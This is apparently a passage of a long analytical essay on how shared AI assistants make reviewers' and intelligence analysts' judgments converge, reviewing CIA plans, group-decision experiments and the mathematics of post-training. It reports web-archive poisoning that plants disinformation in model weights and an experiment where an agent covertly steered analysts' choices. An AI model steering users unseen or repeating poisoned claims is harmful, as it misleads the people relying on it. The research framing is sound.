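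Selection could explain some or all of these differences, because reviewers chose whether to use a model. A reviewer who is short of time may be both more lenient and more likely to use one. A reviewer assigned a paper outside her field may find it hard to judge whether the result matters, so she turns to a model and her review asks for more details about reproducing the result, a request she could have made without the model. In that case, even the change in criteria would come from the reviewer. The same problem applies to the heavy users in the essay trial.

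Comparing AI and human reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers. Comparing a reviewer's work before and after she had a model controls for lasting differences between reviewers, though she may still use the model only for the papers that interest her least. To settle the question, a conference would have to choose at random which reviewers may use a model.

The chair gets the same higher scores and different criteria whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model changes the judgment, the conference could give it better instructions or restrict its use. If the cause is reviewer fatigue, removing the model would not fix it.

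### What scientists choose to study

A 2024 study by Hao and colleagues, as summarised by Abdulhai and colleagues, found that researchers who use AI have three to five times the output and citations of those who don't, while science as a whole covers a smaller range of topics. This resembles Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, in which each of two firms gains by using a shared algorithm, although both would do better if neither used it.

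Selection may affect the individual gains here too, because scientists with more money and larger teams may adopt AI earlier and would probably have published more anyway. Selection explains the narrowing of subjects less easily. One possible reason for the narrowing is that AI helps most where data are plentiful, which draws people towards those subjects.

Something similar could happen in an intelligence office that lets analysts choose some of their own projects. An assistant can help much more with a study of X's armoured brigades, which appear in hundreds of reports, than with a study of a feud among X's generals, which appears in three. Choosing the brigades is sensible for each analyst, but if they all do so, nobody studies the feud. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the reports they wrote, because the problem is the missing report on the feud.

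### The CIA's plans

In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave an unusually detailed public account of the agency's plans to put AI "coworkers" in the platforms analysts already use. Defense One reports that the coworkers will edit text, sort incoming material, flag trends, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and help draft key judgments. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), Ellis expects the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

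Ellis said that the assistant "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That claim is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgments. An analyst can reject the draft, but she will often edit its conclusion before forming her own.

The comparison with tradecraft standards would catch some lapses, such as a likelihood term that doesn't match the evidence. It is a weak test of whether a draft covers the plausible alternatives, since the same model may have suggested the ones the draft includes.

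The CIA wants to buy from several vendors because, Ellis said, it "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. Using several vendors might also help with convergence, but his stated reason was operational freedom. He did not name a company, but earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary then labelled its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the move in court.

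Buying models from several companies to guard against losing a supplier does little to preserve disagreement. An agency with that aim wants a replacement that gives much the same answers as the original, so that it can switch without disrupting anyone's work. To preserve variety of judgment, it needs models that answer differently, and it has to use them at the same time. The errors of different vendors' models also correlate strongly, which further limits the variety gained by using several suppliers.

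DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, wants to take "smart risks" in adopting AI and correct course along the way. "We have to move fast," Ratcliffe said, arguing that no approach to new technology is free of risk. This is reasonable for problems that people notice, such as an assistant that invents a source. Convergence is harder to correct because it looks like good news when drafts agree, coordination goes faster and nobody complains.

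While the AI coworkers are being introduced, only some offices may have them. The agency could use that period to compare how much analysts disagree in offices with and without them. If Ellis's schedule holds, every platform will have one by about April 2028, and the comparison will no longer be possible.

### Opinion within the profession

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, gives the most direct warning about convergence in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (June 2026), a short essay in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. She fears that AI assistants will push analysts towards the most common interpretations, contrary to standards that value dissent and devil's advocacy. She writes that the model influences analysts before they reach a conclusion, by helping to frame the problem and the options, and does so again with each new query. Junior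 analysts may also lose some of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them judgment.

Pfaff offers no data. She also asserts that AI cannot think, based partly on language models' statements that they can't generate new knowledge. Such statements are poor evidence of what a model can do. Her warning about variety doesn't depend on this claim, though, since even a model that thought brilliantly would give twenty analysts much the same answer.

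She makes five recommendations:

- Analysts should mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts they used.
- Agencies should reinforce or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
- They should combine several models with human judgment, so that tools don't all push people towards one answer.
- They should train analysts to recognise a model's errors, biases and overconfidence.
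- They should keep audit logs and review cases in which judgments derived from AI led to mistakes.

Recording prompts seems most useful for detecting convergence, because an agency could then see that five similar drafts began with the same question to the same model. Training will probably help less, because it can teach an analyst to spot an invented source in her own answer but can't show her that nineteen colleagues received the same answer. Reviewing only mistakes would miss an office that converged on a judgment that happened to be right, so auditors should also sample routine work.

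Enforcing the requirements for dissent and structured techniques would not be enough, because the experimental evidence for some of those techniques is weak and there are doubts about assigned dissent.

Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, describes a different danger in the same journal. His *Judgment Under Tempo* argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable work can gradually erode deeper understanding. The pressures he describes rarely cause immediate errors, so an agency that tracks only its error rate could miss them for a long time.

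Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without radical change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. This is a serious objection to keeping analysts away from AI assistants to protect their independence. A policymaker who finds the agencies too slow can ask a model about a country directly, and then no analyst questions the answer.

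In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin starts by defining intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to a service. A president can't sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or count its tanks, so he relies on people who can find out what is happening there and explain what it means.

Under this definition, an analyst who has a model read 400 reports and summarise fifteen of them passes on some of the reading that was delegated to her. If she also asks the model what they mean, she passes on some of the sense-making. A president who asks five agencies has five delegates, but if all five hand most of the work to the same model, he has something closer to one, even though the estimate still lists five agencies.

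### What practitioners say

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that 87% of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so their views may differ from those of an ordinary analyst who covers one country.

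Respondents were optimistic about AI in intelligence work. When asked where AI offers the military the greatest opportunities, 61% chose intelligence analysis and threat assessment, second to cyber defence at 73%. In written answers, most said that AI could take in far more material than people can and free analysts for harder work. "An analyst today drowns in volume," one respondent wrote. Many also expected AI to find patterns and connections that people miss.

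Respondents often added that someone must verify the output, and they warned against automation bias, which is trusting a machine's answer too readily. They disagreed mainly about how far to rely on AI to combine many sources. Some thought it could do this far better than people, while others wanted a human analyst to check every result. A human check is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, judging by the physicians who mostly gave up a correct diagnosis when a model's wrong advice came with a citation.

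The survey also has some bearing on shared errors. Thirty-nine percent of respondents listed people gradually ceding agency to AI among their top threats, and one worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated". Twenty analysts reading the same reports look redundant to a manager, but they give the office twenty chances to notice the blood drive.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite firmer evidence of one way many users could be misled at once. Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab found that English-language content from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, grew from 37 items to about 40,000 in the year to November 2025. They also got Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. Reproducing an article on request is different from repeating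 its claims to an analyst who asks about something else. But once such a claim is in a model's weights, blocking the website doesn't remove it, and models from several companies may have learned it from the same archive.

The evidence about agencies consists of announced plans, opinions and self-reports. None of these officials, writers or respondents provides data on whether analysts inside an agency have agreed with each other more since they began using AI.

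Asking analysts how much the AI influenced them may not reveal much either. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, an AI agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make five choices between reasonable options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Anthropic's researchers randomly chose which options the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts. The analysts followed the agent's preference on almost all of the decisions they made. Afterwards, about half of those surveyed rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's.

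The agent's preferences were random, so it steered different analysts in different directions, but a shared assistant with fixed preferences would steer them all the same way. If each analyst followed it on 95% of choices (an invented figure), about 77% would make all five choices it favoured (0.95⁵), compared with about 3% if they tossed coins. Many would sincerely report that the ideas were their own, and might leave the AI's contribution unmarked under Pfaff's proposed labelling rule.

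## Trials of assistants built to bring out disagreement

People who use a language model as an ordinary assistant usually produce more similar work. Some researchers have built assistants to bring out disagreement instead, for example by getting people to share what only they know or by attacking a view before a group settles on it. Nearly all the trials so far used volunteers who had never met and who messaged each other for less than half an hour.

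### A facilitator that did not know the answer

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile to solve. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship, meaning the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw four ratings of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't.

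| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen only by member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seen only by member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Seen only by member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Held by the whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best, but before the group talks, member 1 has reason to prefer A, member 2 to prefer B and member 3 to prefer C.

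A third of the groups had no help. Another third had a facilitator, run on GPT-5, that wrote to the whole group. In the remaining third, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. The software checked the chat every ten seconds. After a new message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind in under 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again. The scoring followed these rules:

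- A summary scored higher when people were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves.
- A prompt to a quiet member scored higher when one or two people dominated, or when someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten lines.
- Devil's advocacy scored higher when all three members agreed quickly without looking at alternatives, and lower when they were already disagreeing. The message named the group's favourite, picked a rival and gave strong reasons for choosing the rival.

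An intervention also scored lower if the facilitator had recently made one of the same kind, or if the discussion had only just begun.

Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached the correct decision. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did (56.5%). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009 for the two kinds combined).

The facilitator was not given the candidates' ratings or told who was best. However, its instructions listed the subjects on which members had private information, so the shared facilitator could identify member 2, for example, as having the ratings for funding. An agency would need a similar index of which analyst holds which kind of report, and secrecy rules might not allow one.

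The groups with a facilitator used their private information better. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for A, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance, but they made only about half as many repetitions of facts that everyone knew.

But sharing more facts explains little of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to identify A as the best. At least two members had seen enough in 18 of the groups without help, 23 of those with a shared facilitator and 13 of those with private ones. If the facilitated groups had used what they knew only as well as the unaided groups did, about 17 of the groups with a shared facilitator and 14 of those with private ones would have decided correctly.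 In fact, 26 of each did. This is a rough calculation on small numbers, but it suggests that the facilitators mostly helped people act on the facts they had.

Whether a group was scored as acting on the facts depended partly on whether its members agreed. A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, in which case each earned a $1.50 bonus, so a two-to-one vote for A counted as wrong. If a facilitator helped win over the third member, the group's result improved even though its majority choice stayed the same. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether for the right candidate or a wrong one, and they wrote nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. In 11 facilitated groups and eight groups without a facilitator, no member had seen enough to single out A. Six of the 11 still voted unanimously for A, compared with one of the eight.

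The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether dissent lasts. Members knew that only a unanimous correct choice would pay, so we can't tell from their votes whether anyone still had doubts. The puzzle had one right answer, which the pooled facts proved, so giving in did no harm. But the evidence on country X may never settle whether it will attack. If a facilitator helps a coordination meeting reach agreement, and the agency that was worried about the fuel depot drops its footnote, readers of the estimate no longer see that concern.

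The effect of the devil's advocate can't be separated from that of the facilitator's other features either, because no group received it alone. Nearly everyone saw a summary, and 56% of people with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message. Comparing groups that got one with groups that didn't would be misleading, because the software sent it to groups that were agreeing too quickly. To measure its effect, the researchers would have to withhold it at random from half of the groups that qualified.

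The puzzle also suited devil's advocacy. Only one member in three initially favoured A, so an early consensus was often wrong, and one of the other two options was then correct. In an office whose prevailing view is right nine times out of ten, nine challenges out of ten would attack a correct judgment.

A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sports event. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator that posted every 90 seconds, made sure everyone was heard and kept a tally of pros and cons. These groups shared more information, but neither they nor the groups with a human facilitator made significantly better decisions.

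In that task, every member's own facts pointed to the same wrong city, whereas Córdova and colleagues' groups began with three different favourites. The task therefore more closely resembles an office where everyone already thinks X is bluffing. The facilitator was also an older model, kept to a fixed schedule, did not play devil's advocate and had no index of who knew what. Any of these differences could explain why it failed to improve decisions.

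### Challenging the group or challenging the AI

Two of Córdova's co-authors had already tested devil's advocates without the summaries and prompts. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member recorded a prediction and then saw one from a statistical program called RiskComp before the group discussed the case.

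In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined as devil's advocate. It argued against either the majority's first opinion or RiskComp's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion.

Only the version that kept arguing against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.27. Since the researchers tried four versions, one result that barely passes the usual threshold could easily be luck. Arguing against the majority had no measurable effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have been too unconvincing to change the majority's mind, much as human devil's advocates have less effect than authentic dissenters. They also suggest that people may have been less willing to talk after having their opinions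 attacked.

The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by excluding Black defendants with few previous offences from its training data. In the group tasks, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The devil's advocate that argued against RiskComp improved accuracy mainly on the other defendants, so it helped groups least with the defendants RiskComp most often got wrong. Information about RiskComp's training might have helped the devil's advocate find the blind spot, but it had none.

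The groups with this devil's advocate were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest and valued their teammates' contributions less. This is another reason not to choose an assistant by its users' ratings.

When twenty analysts consult one model, its answer is a sensible target for a devil's advocate, because an error in it reaches all of them. In this experiment, the critic and the program it criticised were entirely different systems. An agency could instead have the model criticise its own answer, but a model that has never learned about some kind of deception will probably miss it in both roles.

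### One junior and three seniors

Nobody in those experiments had power over anyone else. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Chiang and colleagues' idea in groups where some members outranked others, in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. Their 2026 experiment compared this approach with a way of protecting the person who disagrees.

Lee and colleagues put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a new team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice. They also said the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, although everyone was paid the same.

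Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument, usually as a question, after every eight messages. In the other 12 it did the same, but the junior could also send it objections privately. GPT-4o reworded these and posted them as its own. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) had proposed this method to shield people from social pressure. The seniors did not know about the relay, so they could not tell the junior's objections from the AI's.

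The table gives the juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7, and how much they typed. Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

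With counterarguments alone, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, and some said the atmosphere was more open. With the relay, they typed about 23% more than without AI but sent no more messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their psychological safety fell sharply, although the relay was meant to raise it.

The first column combines all 24 juniors, which hides how each half changed. The 2025 paper reports exactly the same average and spread of psychological safety for its 12 juniors with AI counterarguments, so the two groups are almost certainly the same people. They had scored 3.67 without AI, so their score rose slightly, though chance could explain the rise. If so, the 12 juniors who used the relay must have started at about 4.83 before falling to 3.17. The overlap also means the 2025 paper does not independently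 confirm the benefits of counterarguments.

According to Lee and colleagues, the relay failed because seniors didn't take the AI seriously and only the junior knew whose opinion they were dismissing. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Ignoring the AI's own objections hurt nobody, but when an objection came from the junior, she had to watch her seniors dismiss it and couldn't defend it as hers without revealing that she had sent it. Some seniors had also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, so it seemed to disagree with everything. The relay also made extra work for juniors, who had to follow the discussion, decide what to send and wait for the AI's next turn.

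Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether any group decided better. The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with a process that still usually went against them. This could do harm in an agency if analysts who feel that someone has presented the other side see less need to insist on a dissenting footnote.

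Each version had only 12 juniors, who were volunteers playing a part for an hour or two. Even so, the explanation fits the Israeli warnings of 2023. The sergeant in Unit 8200 was already willing to speak up, but a superior dismissed her warnings. A relay would have hidden the fact that she had studied Hamas's plan and exercise herself, which was the best reason to listen to her.

Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender edit and approve the AI's wording and choose when it appears. They also suggest making every member answer a counterargument before the group can vote. They have tested neither idea, but the second comes closer to addressing the juniors' complaint. An agency could apply it during coordination by asking each office to write a one-line reply to an objection before clearing the draft.

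### One writing assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, measured variety directly. They asked people to write a short argumentative essay and a short creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some had no AI, some had a single general assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, chosen at random), and the rest had both models at once, in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure.

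GPT-5.2 graded the essays from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people who marked a sample. To measure the variety of ideas, the researchers had another model extract three to five main points from each essay, then calculated how similar these points were across writers. A higher score means less variety.

| | Quality compared with no AI | Similarity of ideas |
|---|---|---|
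| No AI | – | 0.735 |
| One assistant | +0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | +0.23 | 0.737 |

Essays improved with either one assistant or two, and the difference in quality between the two arrangements could be due to chance. Using one assistant made people's ideas significantly more alike (p = 0.033), while the ideas of people with two were about as varied as those of people without AI. Using two assistants may therefore improve writing without making ideas converge, but the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). The differences in similarity are also small, and Kumar and colleagues had to exclude 41% of their recruits, probably because many were automated accounts.

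If the benefit is real, it could come from having two models, from their assigned roles, or from both. An agency would want to know which, because giving one model two sets of instructions costs much less than buying a second model. People with two assistants were also more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused. One complained that ChatGPT "just kept suggesting counterarguments", which was its assigned role.

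About half of the people with one assistant had Claude and half had GPT-5.2, yet their ideas still converged. An agency that gave different models to different analysts would therefore probably not restore all the lost variety, which fits with how similar the models' answers and errors are. It may restore some, but measuring how much would have required another group in which everyone used the same model.

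### Writing down a judgment first

Having analysts record their own estimates before they see the model's is the best supported of the simpler changes an agency could make. It preserves a record of their original opinions, but it is less effective at keeping those opinions from changing once they see the model's estimate.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each expert moved:

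weight on the AI's advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its answer. The average was 0.51, so even experts who had committed to an answer in writing moved about halfway to the AI's. Time pressure seemed to increase the AI's influence.

If the twenty analysts who put the chance of attack at 25%, 40% or 70% moved halfway to the model's 30%, their estimates would become 27.5%, 35% and 50%. The four who had called an attack "likely" would call it a "roughly even chance", and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would halve. But the agency would still have the original estimates on file. It could average them separately, and a reviewer could ask the four analysts what they had seen in the evidence that the others hadn't.

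Experts who record an estimate first may still be swayed less by the AI's answer than people who see it at the outset, but these figures can't show this because they cover only experts who had already given an estimate. Chiang and colleagues' participants also all recorded a prediction first. Some indirect support comes from a 2021 study by Buçinca and others, which, according to Chiang and colleagues, found that people rely too much on AI partly because they hardly think about its recommendations, and that forcing them to think reduces this overreliance. Analysts who wait to see the AI's answer can still benefit from it, since doctors also gained from using AI as a second opinion.

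The form on which analysts record their first judgment should let them answer "I don't know". In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 35% of answers were "I don't know" when people had no AI advice and no money at stake. With AI advice the figure was 1%, and paying people for accuracy raised it only to 7%. An agency that recorded only the judgments analysts made after seeing the AI's advice would lose nearly all of these answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a procedure that would keep them. Participants say whether they lean towards answer A, answer B or neither before they press a button to see the AI's answer.

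An analyst who knows the model's answer is one click away may type any number to get to it. Asking for one sentence of reasons would make that harder, and the sentence would help anyone who later reads the record.

### Questions, lists and separate models

An assistant can ask a question instead of giving an answer. For example, it could ask what X would need in place by day 40 if it were going to attack. Danry and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it simply explained. Because of this result, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o ask questions, but they did not compare questions with plain statements.

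Kumar and colleagues' other experiment is also encouraging. People practised maths problems and later solved similar ones without help. Those who had practised without AI got about 42% right, compared with about 59% for those whose AI tutor gave hints and asked questions instead of giving solutions. But no group had a tutor that gave solutions, so the benefit may come from having any tutor.

Questions can also make analysts converge if everyone gets the same one. "What else could explain this?" leaves more room for different answers than "Could this be pressure over the border treaty?", but a tired analyst will find the open question easier to ignore.

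The evidence on ranked alternatives is more indirect. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, offering writers five AI ideas instead of one did little to keep their stories varied. Deliberately varied ideas seemed to help in a later experiment. So a longer list probably does little to preserve variety if every user sees much the same list.

Ranking may make this worse by steering analysts to the top entry. Suppose the assistant lists four explanations for X's build-up and 80% of the twenty analysts begin with the first one. If they all see the same order, sixteen start with the same explanation. If the assistant varied the order so that each explanation came first for five analysts, their starting points would be spread evenly. It could print a probability beside each explanation so that nobody mistook the order for a ranking. But some analysts would then spend their first hour on an unlikely explanation,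 which is worthwhile if the office has two weeks but not if a report is due by evening.

Assigning different models to different analysts is the hardest of these options to justify, because it costs the most and the writers in Kumar and colleagues' study converged even when they used different models. An agency that already pays for several models might do better to show each analyst two of them, in different roles, after she has recorded her own view.

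### Whether people listen to an AI dissenter, and whether they stop dissenting

An AI can play devil's advocate on every draft more easily than a person can, because it has no career to damage and no colleagues to offend. But in Nemeth and colleagues' experiment, dissent lost its benefit once listeners knew that someone had asked for it.

People know that an AI devil's advocate is following instructions, so it should have the same weakness, and the trials mostly suggest that it does. Seniors gave the AI's objections less weight because they came from an AI. Chiang and colleagues' devil's advocates had no measurable effect when they argued against a majority. One senior in the 2025 paper found the objections useful at first but increasingly ignored them. Córdova and colleagues reported better decisions, but this is only weak evidence against the pattern because the summaries and prompts may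 have produced the improvement.

These devil's advocates ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the models of late 2026 produce far better arguments. That would help with listeners who ignored a weak or repetitive argument, but less with those who ignored the AI because it was an AI. An AI can also point to evidence that an analyst can check for herself, such as two reports about the fuel depot that are missing from the draft. In that case, it hardly matters whether the AI believes that X will attack.

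Some also worry that people will leave dissent to the machine, but there is little sign of this so far. Lee and colleagues estimate that juniors typed about 28 fewer characters when the AI posted counterarguments, but the margin of error runs from roughly 27% less text to 17% more. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the devil's advocate that kept arguing against RiskComp made people write about 200 more words per discussion, though some of those words were replies to the devil's advocate. One junior in the 2025 paper said the AI made her feel less alone in disagreeing, which suggests an AI objection can encourage human ones.

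A twenty-minute discussion is too short to reveal the more likely problem, which would develop over months. A manager who sees a machine-written objection attached to every draft may decide that nobody else needs to write one. A reviewer may accept that objection as the alternative analysis the rules require. The logistics specialist may assume the AI has already covered the fuel depot. Córdova and colleagues raise a similar concern, that groups could get used to a facilitator and lose the ability to organise their own discussions.

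An assistant could avoid much of this by finding analysts who already disagree. If analysts recorded their estimates first, it could find that the specialist put the chance of attack at 70% while most of her office said 25%, and ask her privately whether she would explain why at the next meeting. Her colleagues would then hear from someone who believes the argument and can answer questions about it. She should be free to refuse, because if the assistant passed her estimate to her superiors without her permission, analysts would soon start entering estimates closer to the majority's.

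## Training models to keep minority views

The assistants in these trials ran on companies' existing general-purpose models, and the researchers changed only the instructions. An analyst can ask a model to discuss an unusual explanation, but only if she suspects that one is missing. Developers could instead train models to raise minority hypotheses (explanations that few analysts favour) without being asked.

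### Why post-training narrows answers

The part of post-training that makes high-scoring answers more probable is called reinforcement learning, and the scores come from a reward function. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the reference policy's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the new probability and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

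Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

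R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that it is the only maximiser.

Suppose a model is asked for the best explanation of country X's build-up and answers "bluff" 60% of the time, "limited raid" 30% and "invasion" 10%. The reward function scores these answers 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0.2, the multipliers are e⁵, e⁴ and e²·⁵, or about 148, 55 and 12. Multiplying each original percentage by its multiplier and rescaling to 100% gives 83.5% for "bluff", 15.4% for "limited raid" and 1.1% for "invasion".

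| | Reward | Before | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 1.0 | 60% | 66.2% | 83.5% | 93.6% |
| Limited raid | 0.8 | 30% | 27.1% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| Invasion | 0.5 | 10% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Although the answer "invasion" got half marks, training almost eliminates it. If twenty analysts each ask the model once, the chance that none of them gets that answer rises from 12% before training to 79% after training at β = 0.2.

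*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy assigns a nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy could give. The paper treats this as protection against mode collapse, in which a model gives only one or a few answers. The protection is weak in practice because the probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, an analyst would have to ask about 950 times, on average, to see "invasion" once.

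A narrower range of answers may not harm a reader who wants only the most likely explanation, but it misleads an office that treats twenty matching answers as evidence.

An unusual answer can also score badly because it is unfamiliar, even if raters find it plausible. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. If raters add a bonus of α log π₀(y) for familiarity, the optimal policy becomes proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R(y)/β). Suppose the three explanations are equally good and α/β is 2. Training then cubes the original probabilities, which become 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4% after rescaling, and an invasion loses probability only because it is a less familiar explanation.

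Real training can narrow answers further than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. By the formula, valid answers should keep their relative proportions, but a real model may only be able to approximate them. For example, one version of a model might always give the same valid answer, which the reference policy gave 1% of the time, so its KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Another might give many different answers, 98% of them valid, at a divergence of 0.5. Their scores are 1 − 4.6β and 0.98 − 0.5β, so training favours the repetitive version whenever β is below about 0.005.

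### Three kinds of pluralism

Before training a model for variety, a developer has to decide what kind. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers, separately or in one response that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
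- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective.
- Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as some population does. If 30% of a country's people oppose a war, the model opposes it in 30% of its answers.

Overton pluralism, in which a model lists the reasonable explanations, comes closest to what a factual estimate needs, but each explanation also needs a probability based on the evidence. Otherwise the reader can't tell when one is six times as likely as another. Someone must also decide what counts as reasonable. In 2002, a list of the views that most agencies considered reasonable might have left out the possibility that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

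Steerable pluralism suits a red cell that wants a memo from the viewpoint of X's generals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, and personalisation brings back the risk of sycophancy.

Distributional pluralism suits questions about a population, such as how X's conscripts feel about a war, but it is wrong for judging whether X will attack. If seventeen of twenty analysts share a mistake, a model that matches the distribution of their opinions will give the mistaken answer 85% of the time.

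### Rewarding variety

The simplest remedy is to raise β, the weight on the KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to what it was before training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It compared a strong penalty (β = 0.3) with replay, in which the model keeps practising correct solutions that it found earlier in training. Success meant finding at least one correct solution in eight tries.

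| Task | Method | Diversity score | Success in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the penalty preserved far more variety without reducing success. The untrained model's answers there were already varied, with a score of 0.91, so staying close to it was enough. On MathIR, the penalty kept the model close to a starting point that was bad at the task. Replay did better there, but it needs a checker that can recognise a correct solution, and no such checker exists for the question of whether X is bluffing.

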